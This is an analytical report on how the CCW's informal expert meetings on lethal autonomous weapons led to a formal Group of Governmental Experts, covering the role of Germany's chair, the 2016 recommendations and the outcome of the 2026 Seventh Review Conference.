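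Germany's main proposal was a "transparency instrument". As a "first step", Germany suggested that states use the CCW to publish how they review new weapons. It also supported a formal Group of Governmental Experts "to discuss and propose transparency measures". The proposal was practical because states could publish their procedures without first agreeing on a prohibition. Germany also stressed that it wanted a consensus. Biontino, as chair, later recommended sharing information to build confidence between states.

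Two of the experts invited in 2015 gave some support to the idea of transparency. Sarah Knuckey of Columbia Law School said that transparency would let governments base their discussions on evidence but could not answer the ethical and legal questions by itself. Ian Anthony of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had found little public information about autonomous weapons. He suggested that each country set up a contact point to collect such information, and Sweden offered to work on ideas like this.

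Russia, India and China all thought it was too early to focus on transparency. Russia argued that nobody had fully defined the subject and that discussing transparency would involve states in "hypothetical situations". It also doubted that countries developing the technology would give up a commercial and competitive advantage by being open about it. India warned that talking only about transparency would legitimise the production of the weapons. China said that it was hard to know what most states wanted.

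Other critics thought the proposal was too weak. Human Rights Watch said greater transparency was "not nearly enough" to deal with the concerns these weapons raised. Jody Williams, speaking for a group of women who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, said the CCW would not be responding properly if it dealt only with transparency and weapons reviews. The Red Cross welcomed the attention to reviews but said they were no substitute for considering international options. In 2016 the campaign held a side event on why transparency was not enough.

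Germany called transparency a first step, which partly answers the second group because it leaves room for further measures. It is a weaker answer to Russia and India. A state that does not know which weapons the talks are about can publish its general review procedure, but other states will learn little about autonomous weapons from it. In 2016 India asked more pointedly how often states that conduct reviews had rejected a weapon, which published procedures alone would not show.

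### Did the chair favour his own country?

The 2015 mandate required the chair to report "objectively", a word that does not appear in UNODA's text of the 2016 mandate. Under both mandates, states would have expected Biontino to keep German policy out of his work as chair.

The best evidence that he did not entirely manage this is his handling of transparency. He had raised the idea in his food-for-thought paper and given it a panel in 2015. Ten states spoke after the experts. By Wareham's account, only Germany and Sweden clearly supported the idea, while six others called it premature or wanted to define the weapons first. Biontino then opened the next discussion by referring to "widespread" calls to focus on transparency. This was wrong as a description of the exchange that had just ended. He may have been thinking of earlier sessions, since Britain had proposed transparency measures on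 Tuesday, or of what governments had told him in private.

Biontino's opening words in 2016 were also close to Germany's. Both used the "possibility" of human intervention as the test, which is more specific than a general wish for human control. Still, he had some basis for calling the view shared, because Ireland had observed at the end of the 2015 meeting that almost every delegation that spoke rejected removing human control from life-and-death decisions.

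The 2016 agenda gives less reason to suspect that it favored Germany. "Transparency issues" appear twice, but within broader sessions and no longer as a separate panel. Weapons reviews had most of a morning, which suited Germany, but Britain, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States had all asked for more work on them. The outcome did not especially reflect German positions either. The topics that Wareham lists from the agreed recommendations do not include a transparency instrument, and "appropriate human involvement" replaced "possibility of human intervention".

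The critics don't seem to have seen Biontino as partisan either. Human Rights Watch (2016), which opposed relying on transparency, praised his "valuable work". In 2016 Pakistan repeated China's request that the post rotate geographically, but that was a complaint about who gets the post rather than how Biontino did the job.

The 2016 consultations were off the record, so the published accounts cannot show who first suggested "appropriate human involvement", what Biontino said in his bilateral talks, or whether the German government gave him instructions about the text. Judging by the public record, he seems to have used his position as chair to present a German idea to the other states and to have overstated its support at least once, but he did not insist on it when they wanted something else.

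### Germany after 2016

In December 2016 Germany submitted to the Review Conference a volume on the technology, definition, ethics and law of autonomous weapons. In the formal talks that followed, it still preferred agreement to a quick ban. Human Rights Watch criticised Germany and France for proposing a non-binding political declaration on human control instead of a treaty.

German politicians used stronger language at home. Völkerrechtsblog's *Where does Germany stand on autonomous weapons?* (2020) quotes the coalition agreement between the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats: "We reject autonomous weapon systems that are beyond the control of humans." The parties also wanted to condemn such weapons worldwide, though the article adds that their apparent harmony hid disputes on core issues. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles*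 (2019), Heiko Maas said that killer robots "must never become a reality" and welcomed the principles that CCW members had just adopted. The argument of 2015 and 2016 continued after that. CNAS (2021) notes that states had agreed to retain human responsibility for decisions on the use of force and were now discussing what type and degree of human involvement this required.

By November 2024 Germany was asking for binding limits. In a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting, Germany (2024) said it would work towards "an effective prohibition of fully autonomous weapons systems" within the CCW, and towards regulation of other weapons with autonomous functions. In 2015 it had ruled out fully autonomous weapons for itself but had not sought to prohibit them for everyone. It now wanted states to develop and use any weapon only "within a framework of human control". It believed that states broadly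 agreed on the substance, "whatever language countries choose", and still thought they could find a consensus.

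## How did the expert meetings lead to a formal Group of Governmental Experts?

### A new clause in the mandate

At the April 2015 meeting, at least a dozen states asked for a Group of Governmental Experts. In November the CCW's members agreed only to a third informal meeting, but Ravinath Aryasinha, who presided, secured the clause that let the experts recommend, by consensus, further work to the Fifth Review Conference.

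After the 2014 and 2015 meetings, the members had to argue again each November about what to do next. The clause allowed them to agree on a text in April 2016, eight months before the conference that would act on it. A government that had accepted the text in April would find it awkward to reject the idea in December. The clause also carried a risk for supporters of a formal group, because any state could now block the proposal in April.

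### Five themes and many definitions

Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan, who was to preside over the Review Conference, opened the meeting on 11 April 2016. Wareham counts 94 countries, 12 of which had not ratified the treaty, and calls the turnout unusually high for an informal meeting. Biontino had invited 34 speakers, 12 of them women. He had again circulated a food-for-thought paper, and Canada, France, the Holy See, Japan and Switzerland responded with their own papers. The Red Cross submitted a paper for the first time.

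Biontino arranged the week around five themes: the current state of autonomy, definitions, humanitarian law, human rights and ethics, and security. In the opening debate, most of the 35 countries that spoke supported a formal group, and none opposed it.

Definitions took up all of Tuesday. A record ten countries gave detailed accounts of what they meant by a lethal autonomous weapon, and several described very advanced systems. France described a machine that moves freely, selects and engages targets, and adapts to unpredictable surroundings. Italy's version would adapt regardless of how people had programmed it. Britain repeated its demanding definition and wanted to keep "existing highly automated weapons" out of the discussion. Pakistan used a much simpler test, under which a weapon was autonomous if it could select its own targets.

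At least 16 states said during the week that such weapons did not exist. Egypt's delegation asked why, then, they were so hard to ban, and what purpose national policies on them served. Britain replied in effect that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define". China, India and Russia offered no definition. India called the definitions it had heard "self-serving", since each seemed designed either to prohibit the weapons or to whitewash them.

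India's point was reasonable, as Britain's definition showed. But Gro Nystuen, a Norwegian expert, told delegates that negotiators usually define a weapon at the end of treaty talks, and that treaties do not define every weapon exhaustively. If she was right, the lack of a definition was no reason to delay a formal group.

The other sessions also contributed to the recommendations. Biontino had asked for a thorough discussion of weapons reviews on Wednesday, and 22 states took part. The United States proposed collecting best practices as "an interim step". China saw some value in reviews but called them "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms" and pointed to their failures. Mexico endorsed a ban that afternoon and added that states need not negotiate it in the CCW. On Thursday, Chile's representative told campaigners to "put us on the list" of countries that wanted a ban. In the security sessions,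 Vadim Kozyulin of Russia warned of an arms race, while Collin Koh of Singapore thought most countries would be unable to afford autonomous naval systems.

### Four drafts

Biontino handed out draft recommendations on Tuesday morning, before these debates had finished. Non-governmental organisations were addressing the meeting at the time, demanding stronger action. He said that every element of the draft came from the previous year's discussions or from Monday's.

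Biontino then held three rounds of consultations, on Wednesday evening and over lunch on Thursday and Friday, which took more than four hours. Wareham describes "intense negotiations". States rejected or amended three versions before accepting the fourth on Friday afternoon, and Biontino brought down the gavel at about 5:50 p.m.

The agreed text, document CCW/CONF.V/2, is cautiously worded. Under it, the Review Conference "may decide to establish" an open-ended group to explore and agree on "possible recommendations on options". States could already set up such a group, so the first phrase gave them no new right, but it mattered politically because no government in the room had objected.

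The text also turned the quarrel over definitions into work for the group, which would identify the weapons' characteristics and draw up a working definition. It would then consider:

- compliance with humanitarian law, and ethical and moral questions
- the effects on regional and global stability, and on how readily states go to war
- the risks of an arms race and of the weapons spreading, including to armed groups
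- the risks from cyber operations

A further passage stressed the importance of views on "appropriate human involvement", a phrase chosen as a compromise between rival wordings about control and judgment. Another said that the talks should not prejudge discussions elsewhere, which suited countries such as Mexico that did not want to depend on the CCW.

Many states supported having the group meet for about six weeks over 2017 and 2018, but states could not agree on the length by Friday. They left the length out and deferred it to later consultations in a footnote.

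Several delegations made clear that they were accepting the text reluctantly. China was not satisfied but could live with it. India could live with the mention of weapons reviews once the others had added "in the context of LAWS". Cuba supported India and accepted the text "in the spirit of it being a compromise". Russia had the strongest reservations. It called the recommendations "informal", said they would not prejudge the Review Conference, and considered more formal talks "premature" while states still disagreed about what they were discussing. Russia let the recommendation pass but remained free to oppose the group in December.

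Biontino called the week "an interesting journey with ups and downs" and said that states could "now concentrate on substance".

### The chair's report and the September meeting

UNODA publishes Biontino's own report on the meeting separately from the recommendations. On Friday he presented a 16-page draft of the report, much shorter than the previous year's, and took comments from China, India, the Netherlands and Britain.

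Biontino introduced the report to a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference on 1 September 2016. Roele's *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* (2016) gives the main points. Biontino warned that autonomous weapons could behave unpredictably, especially when they met one another, and could make conflicts more unequal. He noted a widespread understanding that the state operating a weapon is responsible for the consequences, and he recorded some states' view that existing weapons reviews were inadequate. According to Roele, he also recommended that the conference *should* set up a group in 2017, which is firmer wording than the "may decide" that states had agreed to in April.

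Twenty-seven states, the European Union, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch explicitly endorsed the group. China was among them, though in April it had been barely willing to accept the recommendations. India spoke more vaguely of "continued consideration". The United States thought a formal group premature and wanted further informal talks first. Russia argued similarly, saying that the weapons had no standard definition and were not operational. It also pointed out that a recommendation was not a requirement.

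### December 2016

The Fifth Review Conference still set up the group and gave it ten days of meetings in 2017. Many had wanted six weeks over two years, or about fifteen days a year.

The United States or Russia could have blocked the group's creation with a single objection, but neither objected. They probably agreed because they risked little by doing so. The group would have no mandate to negotiate a treaty, each country could still block any result it disliked, and the group would have to come back to the members after a year. Both had also allowed the recommendation through in April. Refusing would have set them against nearly everyone else and encouraged the others to take the subject to a forum where no single state has a veto.

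Campaigners, who knew two precedents well, had raised that possibility in June. In 1996 the First Review Conference adopted only a weak protocol on landmines, and Canada then launched separate talks that produced the Mine Ban Treaty a year later. After the Third Review Conference failed to deal with cluster munitions in 2006, Norway launched separate talks that led to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions.

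### The delay in 2017

The group was due to meet for the first time on 21 August 2017, but the UN cancelled the session because some member states had not paid their contributions. The convention's finances were already a concern the previous September, when a UN official briefed the preparatory meeting on them.

Biontino's informal event on 30 August therefore took place between sessions. It had no mandate and could not take decisions, but it let diplomats and campaigners discuss the subject before the next scheduled session.

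The group finally met from 13 to 17 November 2017, for half the ten days the Review Conference had granted. Amandeep Singh Gill of India chaired it, so the chair came from a different region, as Pakistan and China had wanted. Delegates agreed that humanitarian law applies fully to lethal autonomous weapons and that the group should continue in 2018.

### Was the 2016 result too weak?

Human Rights Watch thanked Biontino for his work, but the campaign it coordinated was disappointed with the text. In a report, Wareham called the recommendations "unambitious" because they conveyed no urgency about keeping humans in control. The campaign thought a group should produce more than "options", and it feared a long process with a weak result or none. It still supported the group, though "not at any cost".

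The complaint about the text is fair, but Biontino is harder to blame for the missing ambition. China was barely willing to accept the fourth draft, and Russia thought the step premature. A firm instruction to negotiate would almost certainly have failed that Friday, and the states would have gone to the Review Conference with only Biontino's own report. He might have pressed harder for a fixed number of weeks, which had wide support, but nobody has published an account of who resisted.

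The fear of a long process has proved better founded.

### The group's record since then

In 2019 the CCW's members adopted eleven guiding principles from the group's work. In 2021 the Sixth Review Conference could not agree to start negotiations, and the group continued its work. Members gave it a more concrete task in 2023. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), they asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands took the chair and from 2024 revised a "rolling text" from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that this text was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries supported using it that way.

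The group agreed on its elements in early September 2026. The fullest description is in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The elements cover weapons that can kill and can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. They exclude a weapon if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment. States should limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and should be able to stop the weapon where feasible. Responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

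The working definition that Biontino's recommendations had called for took ten years. It is far less demanding than the British and French definitions of 2016, since the machine need not understand a commander's intentions or adapt to anything. The earlier assurance that such weapons do not exist no longer holds under this definition. According to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), countries are already developing and using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

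The Red Cross objected that the group had only restated general principles of humanitarian law and had not agreed on any prohibitions or restrictions. Three weeks later, a *Washington Post* report on the final day of the talks revealed part of the reason. American and Russian diplomats had insisted on removing several safeguards. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays the story, these included a requirement that humans review targets selected by artificial intelligence. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, adds that requirements for the weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable" were also removed. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The Pentagon's own 2023 directive contained provisions similar to some of those deleted,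 but President Trump had ordered a revision of it in June.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, had to make the next decision. Support for a treaty was very broad by then. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the CCW's members to negotiate. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine countries, including China, abstained. Halfway through the conference, the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

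Governments had proposed three mandates for the group. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States argued for a non-binding document, which it said states could update as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

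| Mandate | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The most detailed account of the bargaining is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but his record of the successive drafts is informative. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, states had put the main parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets to mark them as disputed. During the last night, supporters of a treaty gave up the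 word "protocol". At about two in the morning, they were offering to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly refused both phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, without adopting its agenda or rules of procedure. The group will now write an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. This goes further than collecting elements, and much further than the "options" of 2016. But the hardest question, whether the instrument should be binding, is still undecided, and the states that oppose binding rules can veto them.

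Opinions of the outcome divided much as they had in 2016. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had presided, issued a statement calling it "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). One diplomat said that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but "at least it remains a possibility" (Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

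Some campaigners have given up on the CCW. The subtitle of Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) is "We must take the issue elsewhere", and Løvold agrees. The landmine and cluster munition treaties support their case, since both came about outside the CCW. But 日本時事新聞 points out that a protocol binds only the states that join it, so one without the United States, Russia, China and North Korea would leave their weapons unregulated. The same would be true of a separate treaty. Supporters could answer that a CCW text weak enough for all of those countries to accept might not regulate the weapons either.

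The group's next session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027, and a second follows from 30 August to 3 September.
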